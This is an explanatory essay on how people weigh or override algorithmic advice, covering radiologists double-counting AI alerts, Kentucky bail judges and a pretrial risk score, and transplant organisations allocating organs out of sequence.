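Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 60 of those 100 and of 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The shadow is six times as common among the sick (60% against 10%), so its likelihood ratio is 6. Of the 150 patients with a shadow, 60 are sick, so a radiologist who sees one should put the probability of disease at 40%.

Now suppose an AI examines the same X-ray and raises an alert, as it does whenever the shadow is there and never otherwise. The radiologist has already seen the shadow, so the alert adds no information and the probability is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the alert as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 6 again, from 2:3 to 4:1, and arrives at 80%.

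Giving the AI too little weight reduces this mistake but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.26, the factor of 6 shrinks to about 1.6 (6 to the power 0.26), and the radiologist estimates a roughly 52% chance of disease. That is still too high, and enough to change the decision if the rule is to treat whenever disease is more likely than not.

If the alert had come from independent and equally strong evidence, such as a blood test, 80% would have been correct and 52% far too low. The same habit leads doctors to give an AI too much weight when it repeats what they already know and too little when it adds something new.

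Overlap can move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability for a disease that 10% of patients have. Taken alone, that is a reason for concern. But if the X-ray has an obvious shadow, for which the AI would usually give a much higher figure, 30% is mildly reassuring. In the experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% led radiologists to raise their estimates on average, when combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

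Clinical history carries less of this risk because much of it is not in the image. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an opaque patch on a lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one. The AI was not given that information, so a doctor who uses it adds something new to the AI's prediction.

### What decides between too much trust and too little

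These studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Researchers who plant errors in half of the recommendations are looking for doctors who follow them, and will find some even among sensible doctors. A doctor who knows that a tool is usually right has good reason to lean towards its answer, and will sometimes be wrong when somebody has secretly made the tool less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's ordinary predictions and compared the weight doctors gave them with the weight they deserved. A radiologist could easily do badly on both tests, as inexperienced mammogram readers did within a single study.

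How easily a doctor can check the output probably matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts a mark on an image, which the doctor can verify by looking at that spot, with a written diagnosis, which takes almost as much reasoning to check as to produce. That could explain why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

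To decide how much weight to give an AI's advice, a doctor has to judge their own reliability as well as the AI's. In the X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. Because most participants did a poor job of combining their own judgment with the AI's, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone (discussed later, under changes to review).

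## Bail judges who overrule a risk score

In the experiments with teachers and doctors, researchers could check each decision against a correct answer, but they often can't do this for bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial, must first put up money, or stays in jail. The judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant skips court or commits a crime, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble.

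*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and those in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

### From points to a recommendation

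Kentucky has used some form of risk score for these decisions since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 to mid-2013 was a checklist that estimated the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
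| Active warrant for failing to appear, or a past failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (Class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Past failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
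| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with a pending case, a past misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date for a misdemeanour and no local address scored 13, or moderate. If the same defendant also had no verified income, the score was 14, or high.

A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

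In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, began requiring judges to consider the risk level and recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The points predict what a defendant might do, but the recommendation also depends on a judgment about how much risk the state should accept. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so it set the cut-off for recommending release at 14, and about 90% of cases scored below that. Judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third of cases. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a law meant to match what judges were already doing would have recommended release only for scores below 4.

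### How far judges followed it

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released all low- and moderate-risk defendants, raising the group's release rate from 63% to 100%. The rate actually rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had dropped below its pre-reform level.

The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges waived money bail for more than 70% of them, and others almost never did.

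Stevenson and Doleac found a similar spread among sentencing judges in Virginia. In 2002 the state gave these judges a score designed to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders diverted went from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of the offenders recommended for diversion, and the most lenient diverted almost 70%.

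### A natural experiment at the cut-off

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concluded from about 131,000 first bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013 that the recommendation mattered more than these averages suggest. The state calculated the score the same way throughout that period, so a change in scoring could not explain a change in judges' behaviour.

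Her broadest comparison uses high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation before or after the law, as a control group. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half.

A narrower comparison looks at defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation for release. Judges waived money bail 12.7 points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation does not account for all of that gap. The officer also called one defendant "moderate" and the other "high", and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of those differences already existed before the reform,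 when the gap was 6.5 points. Albright therefore subtracts one gap from the other:

gap after = recommendation + label + felony record

gap before = label + felony record

The difference is 6.2 percentage points. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

The subtraction assumes that judges heard the risk level equally often in both periods. Before the reform, an officer could leave it out, in which case the earlier gap understates the label's effect and some of the 6.2 points is due to the label. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). On that basis, the label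 could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation alone would then have raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cut-off where the recommendation changes.

That range reflects uncertainty about the size of the label's effect and treats the 80% as exact. It does not include chance variation, which is considerable because the pre-reform data span less than three months. Albright's separate check of people arrested for a misdemeanour with a score of zero supports the conclusion. Judges could tell without a formula that these people were low-risk, yet the share for whom they waived money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the reform, from 66%.

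Albright's increase of 15 points and Stevenson and Doleac's increase of four are compatible because Albright counts decisions to waive money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac count people who left jail, including those who paid. A defendant whose bail was waived but who would have paid it anyway adds only to Albright's increase. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This may have left judges with a more serious mix of cases, which would hold down the overall release rate even as judges became more lenient with any given defendant. Albright excluded those minor offences from her data.

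### The recommendation as cover

If judges already knew the risk level, a recommendation based on it told them nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it changed what a mistake would cost them. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

*p·M* > *q·D*

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and *M* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the harm to the judge from having jailed someone. *D* tends to be small because nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

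Suppose *M* is 20, *D* is 2 and *q* is one-half. The judge sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and a judge who follows the recommendation takes only half the blame for any misconduct. *M* falls to 10, and the judge tolerates a risk of up to 10%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant has not changed.

The evidence fits this account, but it also fits others. Judges may have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow a default than to give a reason for departing from it. Either motive would also produce more lenient decisions without any new information about risk. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, she cites a report that New York City judges, during recent attempts at bail reform, often said in court that they were releasing people only because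 the law forced them to.

If she is right, authority in these decisions also passes from the system to the reviewer. In lent authority, a person's signature gives standing to a machine's output. In Kentucky, the judge could put some of the blame on the recommendation. Both can happen in the same case, when the judge points to the recommendation and the legislature points to the judge's discretion. The Intercept (2020) adds that a risk score can give bail decisions a "veneer" of science and quieten critics who say ending cash bail frees dangerous people.

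This kind of cover favours whichever decision the system recommends. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain takes a greater personal risk than if there had been no recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Whoever writes the recommendations can therefore push decisions in either direction. McKay notes this when mentioning a change that increased immigration detention, a case discussed later.

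### Whether the recommendation widened racial gaps

Albright (2024) also compared Black and white defendants in an earlier version of the paper, from March 2024. Before the reform, judges waived money bail at similar rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants in both groups. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and a gap appeared between white and Black defendants with identical scores.

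Most of that gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge's response to the reform to differ, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Over half of Kentucky's counties have hardly any Black defendants, while in a handful they make up more than 30%. Uneven responses across counties can therefore produce a statewide racial gap even if each judge treats all of their own defendants alike.

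The finding no longer appears in the abstract or main text of the April 2025 version, though without a retraction. That version also lowers the main estimate for marginal cases from 50% to between 30% and 40%. In December 2025, Albright's CV listed the paper as under revision for a journal. The racial gap is therefore best treated as provisional. It has some support from earlier work on the same reform by Stevenson, who also found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient.

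### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

None of this shows whether Kentucky's judges were right to overrule the score. Of the people released before trial there in 2018, 79% appeared in court and 89% faced no new charges, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. Those figures leave out the defendants whom judges kept in jail, who might have done just as well or much worse.

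This gap in the record makes it impossible to calculate *c* and *w*, the shares of wrong and right outputs that a reviewer reverses. When a judge overrules a recommendation to release, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Comparing the defendant with released defendants who had the same score does not solve the problem, because a judge may have released them for reasons the score leaves out, such as a relative who promised to bring them to court.

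In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and turned them into a recommendation. The version they studied was in use from 2016 to early 2020.

They first hold the release rate fixed. A judge who releases only the safest-looking half of defendants will see less misconduct among them than one who releases 90%, even if both are equally good at ranking people by risk. So if a judge releases 70% of defendants, the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, will match it exactly. Any difference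 in misconduct then reflects how well the judge chose whom to release.

The judge's record shows how many of the people she released missed court or were rearrested, say 20%. The algorithm's record is incomplete because judges jailed some of the 70% of defendants with the lowest risk scores, so no one can observe how they would have behaved if released.

Researchers can estimate the missing part because cases in the city reach judges more or less by chance, so each judge sees a similar mix of low-scoring defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct among 14% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 16%. The groups started out alike, so the rise must come from the extra people the more lenient judges release. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18%. The judge's 20% is two points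 worse, so her overrides did more harm than good.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation at many score cut-offs to match every judge's release rate. They allowed for chance variation in each judge's results before counting how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm. The method does not require judges to agree with one another about who is dangerous.

The method's weak point is that it extends the line beyond what judges actually did. Assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail instead would be useless, since the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got similar results with differently shaped lines, and with a version that went no further than the most lenient judge and put limits on the rest.

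### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

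An administrator would have had trouble identifying the better judges. They were no more experienced than the others, had similar demographics and political affiliations, and included both strict and lenient judges. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

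The better judges made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, the researchers modelled what the judges usually did with a given set of recorded facts, leaving out anything else the judges had noticed. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other things they noticed were useful. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which means they would have made better decisions by following their usual habits and ignoring whatever else they noticed.

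The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to warning signs that do predict it. They also set money bail more often. The better judges more often set conditions such as addiction treatment or mental health counselling.

The weaker judges also became much more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the better judges gave far more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about causes suggestive. They did not test whether a weaker judge would improve by adopting the better judges' priorities.

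The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes. This suggests that the weaker judges were not simply putting another goal, such as preventing violence, ahead of avoiding missed court dates. By law, bail judges in that city may also consider only the risk of misconduct. That makes their decisions easier to assess than sentencing decisions, such as those in Virginia, where a judge may legitimately weigh punishment and other aims that a risk score does not measure.

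The comparison takes each judge's release rate as given, so it cannot show how many people a court should release. In Kentucky, the release rate was the main point of dispute. A Kentucky judge who overruled two-thirds of the recommendations could have been excellent at telling risky defendants from safe ones and still have defeated the purpose of the law.

### Two judges and one score

Suppose two judges in the same courthouse each see 100 defendants with a risk score of 10, and the recommendation for all of them is release without money bail. Judge A overrules it and sets bail for 30 defendants, and Judge B does so for 80. None of those defendants can pay, so they stay in jail. Suppose also that 20 of each judge's 100 defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released, and that neither judge can tell which 20.

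| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, all leading to jail | 30 | 80 |
| Released | 70 | 20 |
| Released, then misconduct | 14 | 4 |
| Jailed, but would have caused no trouble | 24 | 64 |

Judge B jails 50 more of every hundred defendants than Judge A does, although both use the same score and rule. This is an example of inconsistent override. Judge B has no more skill than Judge A, since 20% of the people each judge released went on to commit misconduct. But a newspaper that counted cases of misconduct would find 14 for Judge A and 4 for Judge B. No count would include the 40 additional people Judge B jailed who would not have committed misconduct.

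Now suppose Judge A knows something useful about the defendants that the score doesn't capture. She still overrules 30 recommendations, but her 30 include 12 of the 20 defendants who would have caused trouble. Only 8 of the 70 people she releases commit misconduct, or about 11%, and she jails 18 harmless people instead of 24. She still treats people with identical scores differently, but now doing so does some good. Her override rate is the same as before, so it doesn't show the improvement.

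Real information can therefore justify a judge in treating two defendants with the same score differently, but it can hardly justify a 50-point gap between judges who draw their cases from the same pool, because special circumstances should be about equally common in both courtrooms. In Kentucky, judges sit in different counties, so some of the spread between them may reflect different defendants or local services, though it is hard to explain a range from almost never to more than 70% by those differences alone.

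The information must also be new. Kentucky's checklist already adds two points for having no verified local address. A judge who overrules the recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant because he has no local address therefore counts the same evidence twice. A radiologist makes the same mistake by treating an AI's alert as independent evidence when it is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw. A defendant's untreated psychosis is a better reason, since the checklist does not cover mental illness. Even then, it supports jail only if it makes misconduct more likely and a treatment condition would not address that risk.

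Most scores also leave out defendants' finances. One defendant can easily pay bail of $1,000 while another will stay in jail because he can't, so judges who set the same amount for both are treating them very differently. The better judges considered defendants' finances, which may have helped them avoid jailing people by accident.

### Judges before an election

Voters see the same lopsided evidence as the newspaper in the example. Stevenson and Doleac note that most state trial judges must win elections or seek reappointment, and that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches. A defendant's risk does not depend on when the election is, so the harsher sentences are a response to outside pressure.

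Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined whether such scrutiny makes judges use a bail algorithm better. The judges they studied face competitive partisan elections in a jurisdiction the abstract doesn't name. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice shortly after the vote. Misconduct rates changed little.

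The judges agreed with the algorithm more often before each election, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring only the rate of agreement. But two high-risk defendants with the same record could get different decisions because one came to court in October and the other in December. Albright's account of blame would predict this, since releasing someone against a recommendation to detain is the hardest decision to defend to voters.

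The small change in misconduct suggests that jailing these extra defendants did little for public safety. They may have been too few to move the overall rate, even if some were dangerous. Angelova and colleagues conclude that more scrutiny, at least from partisan elections, will not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

Pressure from above can also push judges towards release. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state adopted a risk score as part of a wider bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints judges there, and that two governors in a row had championed criminal justice reform. The state also changed much else about its bail system, so comparing it with Kentucky cannot show how much of the fall came from how New Jersey chooses its judges.

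## Transplant organs offered out of order

When transplant staff override a computer's ranking, the patients they pass over rarely find out, whereas a defendant whom a judge jails against a recommendation at least knows what the judge decided.

### How the ranking works

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. About 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations, working under government contracts, find donors, recover their organs and distribute them. For each donated organ, a computer program selects the waiting patients who could receive it, based on blood type, body size and similar traits, and ranks them in a list called the match run. Patients generally rank higher if they are sicker, have waited longer or are nearby. For kidneys, waiting time counts most (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*).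 Children get extra priority, as do people whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys.

The organisation must offer the organ to the first patient's doctor, then to the second's, and so on until somebody accepts. Doctors routinely decline, because the program can identify only possible matches and the organ may turn out to be the wrong size or come from too old a donor. An organ that reaches the 200th patient has still been offered in order if the doctors of the first 199 had the chance to take it.

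Allocation out of sequence departs from this order. Staff usually do it through an open offer, in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, a study of kidney placement, distinguishes patients skipped by procurement organisations from those skipped by transplant programmes. A surgeon who declines a kidney for one patient has weighed that kidney against that patient's needs, but with an open offer nobody does this for the patients at other hospitals who were next in line.

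Staff enter a code for each patient they bypass. In a June letter (OPTN 2025), the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the national allocation rules, lists the codes that indicate an out-of-sequence allocation and criticizes most of them.

| Code | Official reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 861 | Transport problems, such as distance or weather | Staff explain it in free text, which is hard to analyse |
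| 862 | Urgent need to place the donor's organ | Same as 861 |
| 863 | An attempt to place the organ faster | Staff use it where 861 or 862 would fit better |
| 887 | Same as 863, but entered by the software | None given |
| 799 | Other | Staff follow no consistent logic in using it |

Code 863 accounted for 96% of the out-of-sequence lung transplants that Halpern, Singh and colleagues examined in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*. They point out that the code could cover a problem with the patient, the logistics or the cost.

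Counts based on these codes can be too low or too high. Some staff phone hospitals directly and record an open offer only if it succeeds, and sometimes the receiving hospital has to enter ordinary refusals for the patients it skipped. But staff also use code 799 for harmless reasons, such as when the program produces a second list for the same organ and some patients have already refused it.

### From last resort to routine

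Organisations once skipped patients on the waiting list only to avoid wasting an organ. The share of transplants allocated out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the chair of the network's working group on the practice. The New York Times analysed more than 500,000 transplants and found that organisations skipped patients for nearly 20% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier (also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored*, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review, in *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, puts the 2024 figure at 19%. The figures for 2024 are close, but those for earlier years differ more, so the sixfold increase is approximate.

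Kidneys were allocated out of sequence most often, in 22.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share for livers rose from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. The share for lungs rose from 4% to 10% after a new ranking formula took effect in March 2023.

### Whether skipping saves organs

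A match run sets an order of priority, so overriding it can't be judged right or wrong the way overriding a diagnosis can. Procurement organisations say that skipping patients saves organs. A kidney lasts up to 48 hours outside the body, and every refusal uses up some of that time. After many refusals, a hospital known for taking difficult organs may be the last chance to use the kidney. The president of the organisations' association told the Times that they leave the list only for lower-quality organs that doctors have repeatedly refused. If so, the skipped patients lose little, because their own doctors would probably have refused too.

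Yu and colleagues tested this with pairs of kidneys from the same donor. They found 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 with one kidney that went to a patient in sequence and one that did not. Two kidneys from one donor are usually of similar quality, so if a surgeon near the top of the list accepts one, the other should not be hard to place. In 2020, organisations typically reached rank 393 before they began skipping patients for the other kidney. By 2024 they typically began at rank 28, although a kidney is usually defined as hard to place only after about 100 or more refusals. In 2024, only 15% of the kidneys placed out of sequence went to the hospital that had accepted the donor's other kidney.

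The defence may still hold for some of these kidneys. One kidney of a pair can have an injury or an awkward blood vessel that the national data do not record. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant, made up 58% of the out-of-sequence group. A hospital that has just accepted one risky kidney may be unwilling to take another. But these explanations do not account for such a large change in four years. The Times also found that 37% of the kidneys allocated out of sequence in 2024 had above-average quality scores.

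The evidence on waste is less direct. The network's page *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* notes that more organs went unused as skipping increased. The defence could still be right, because organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, and even more might have gone unused without skipping. Comparing organisations is more informative. Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often an organisation skipped patients for livers and how many organs it obtained per donor. This comparison could still miss a benefit of skipping if the organisations that skip most also handle the most difficult organs.

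He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring*, found that the out-of-sequence share of kidney transplants fell from 20.2% to 16.8% in the year to October 2025, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from about 70% to 72%. Less skipping therefore did not increase waste overall, but organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys and may have left behind kidneys that nobody would have wanted.

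The decline partly supports the defence, because it came entirely from better kidneys, where skipping is hardest to justify. Among kidneys with the worst quality scores, about 30% went out of sequence in both years. The network changed the scoring formula between the two years, so the categories do not contain exactly the same kinds of kidney.

### How the recipients fared

Patients who receive out-of-sequence organs do about as well as other recipients. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two recipients of a pair in survival or in how long the kidneys lasted. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) reported the same result over four years at the University of Wisconsin, but it included only 89 out-of-sequence recipients and could have missed a sizeable difference.

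The lung study is the best evidence for the defence. Out-of-sequence lungs came from more medically complex donors and travelled further, yet their recipients left hospital sooner and had less early rejection. But those recipients had also been less ill, with 14% in hospital before the transplant compared with 33% of the others. The study included only lungs that surgeons transplanted, so it cannot show how many would otherwise have gone unused.

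Good outcomes among recipients show that the organs were usable, but not that skipping people on the list was necessary. They also leave out the people who would have received those organs if the list had been followed.

### Who moved up the list

The paired kidneys also show who benefits, since the donors are the same in both columns.

| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
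|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median rank | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Female | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Some of this follows directly from skipping down the list, because waiting time largely determines a patient's rank and those further down tend to have waited less. Medical judgement can explain some of it too. Parajuli and colleagues argue that an older patient needs a kidney to last for fewer years and may gain more from a prompt transplant. In their hospital, the out-of-sequence recipients were older and had waited about 400 fewer days, but did not differ by race or sex. It is much harder to find a medical reason for favouring people with degrees or private insurance.

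Hospitals had an incentive to choose healthier patients because regulators and insurers judge them on how many patients survive the first year after a transplant. About 80% of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but the figure was below 40% when organisations skipped the list. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came in. One hospital told the Times that its list held people who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs, which would be a sensible reason to call them first. Doctors elsewhere said they listed patients who lived nearby or had fewer complications.

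The gains were also concentrated in certain hospitals. ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access* describes an analysis by Lin and colleagues of 3,644 donors whose livers were allocated out of sequence between 2022 and 2024. Eleven transplant centres accounted for more than half of the gains from bypassing others. Seven of those eleven were also among the most often bypassed, so a hospital could benefit from one organisation's decisions while another organisation regularly bypassed it. The organisations differed as much as the bail judges did, with some skipping patients for 3.5% of livers and others for 40%.

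### The pressure to place organs

In November 2020, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) finalised a rule that grades procurement organisations on how many donors they find and how many organs they get transplanted. The lowest-graded organisations could lose their contracts from 2026. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher interviewed in *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs* (Glasgow, 2025), links the rise in skipping to this scrutiny.

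The grade gives an organisation the same credit for a transplant whoever receives the organ. It falls if staff follow the list and the organ spoils, but rises if they skip 400 people and a hospital accepts the organ. This is a form of outside pressure, because it gives staff a reason to skip patients that is unrelated to who should come first. Organisations can also have a financial reason to skip patients, since hospitals pay them a set fee per organ and placing one quickly lowers staff costs.

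The timing does not prove that the rule caused the increase. In March 2021 the network also began distributing kidneys over wider areas, which meant more hospitals to contact and more complicated transport. Studies of national trends cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes.

### How exceptions become a second rule

Many of the individual decisions have a plausible defence. In 2023 a Los Angeles organisation, OneLegacy, had less than 12 hours to place a heart. After trying only the first two patients on the list, it made an open offer to a hospital that was already sending a surgeon for the same donor's lungs. The hospital gave the heart to the 115th patient, and the man in eighth place died six weeks later.

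In another case, doctors at a hospital in Illinois cancelled a transplant after the kidney had arrived. The procurement organisation let the hospital keep the kidney for another patient, which avoided a further journey. But 15-year-old Marcus Edsall-Parr was first on the list, the kidney had been outside the body for only ten hours, and his surgeon had offered to collect it.

Once staff expect to make such exceptions, their idea of when to make them becomes a policy. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis began requiring open offers for kidneys that had spent 12 hours outside the body, then cut the limit to eight hours and later to six. The choice of cut-off can have a large effect. Suppose each patient's doctor has a 5% chance of accepting a kidney, independently of the others. An organisation that gives up on the list after 100 refusals would do so for about 0.6% of kidneys (0.95¹⁰⁰), while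 one that gives up after 28 would do so for about 24% (0.95²⁸).

Real refusals are not independent, because one surgeon often decides for several patients on the list. But the example shows how a last resort can turn into a second rule without anyone proposing it. Under the first rule, the organ goes to the highest-ranked patient whose doctor accepts it. That rule went through institutional oversight, with published criteria and public comment. Under the second, which developed separately inside each organisation, staff try the first few dozen patients and then pick a hospital.

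Case-by-case review is poorly suited to catching this pattern. The network's oversight committee took no action in more than 99.5% of the cases it reviewed, usually because it concluded that the organ had been at risk of going to waste. Each of those conclusions may have been reasonable, but the committee could reach them without asking whether skipping patients a fifth of the time was acceptable, or whether the same hospitals kept benefiting.

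### The dispute over the wastage provision

Federal regulations let a transplant programme give an organ to "any medically suitable candidate" if it would otherwise go unused. When CMS was drafting the 2020 grading rule, procurement organisations objected that they sometimes ran out of time while following the list. CMS pointed to this provision and replied that the limits of the allocation system did not excuse failing to place a usable organ, according to the network's March 2025 plan (OPTN (2025)).

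The health department, to which CMS belongs, has since told the network that the provision does not authorise out-of-sequence offers by procurement organisations. On its reading, only transplant programmes may use the exception, and only when an organ would otherwise go to waste. An organisation that followed the CMS reply could therefore be breaking the allocation rules.

The network's June 2025 letter defines allocation out of sequence as a departure that is "not consistent with OPTN policy", but says that the wastage provision permits some of it. The bypass codes don't distinguish permitted departures from forbidden ones, so nobody knows how many of the departures in the 19% figure broke the rules.

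On 21 February 2025, the health secretary directed the network to clarify its policies, enforce them, publish its trials of faster placement and propose a public tool showing how often patients lose access to organs through out-of-order offers. The directive also called for a ban on offering organs to hospitals instead of to individual patients. The network estimated that new rules on offers and permitted exceptions would take 19 to 36 months from approval of its plan.

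Public figures came sooner, in August 2025, when the department launched a dashboard. It shows potential out-of-sequence allocation by organisation and period, according to *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency within the department that oversees the network. The share shown for June 2025 was 15.2% across all organs. Skipping had therefore fallen from its 2024 level before the dashboard appeared, perhaps because of the directive or the press coverage.

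The rules have changed more slowly. According to OPTN (2026), a summary of a January 2026 board meeting, the working group's proposals were still conceptual and had yet to go through legal review and public comment. They included a standard fast route for hard-to-place kidneys, regular audits, and a requirement to make every offer electronically to a named patient. Another proposal would save time while keeping the order of the list, by having several hospitals consider an organ at once and giving it to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it. In August 2026, Parajuli and colleagues were still calling for a standard record of why kidneys leave the sequence.

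### Patients who never learn they were skipped

Patients cannot appeal a decision they don't know about, and they rarely learn where they stand on a match run, which is created anew for each organ. The codes for transport, urgency and faster placement require a written justification. The bypassed hospitals are supposed to receive it, but patients get no such notice. Even the hospitals may be unaware of the decision, Yu (2026) says in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, an interview about the kidney study.

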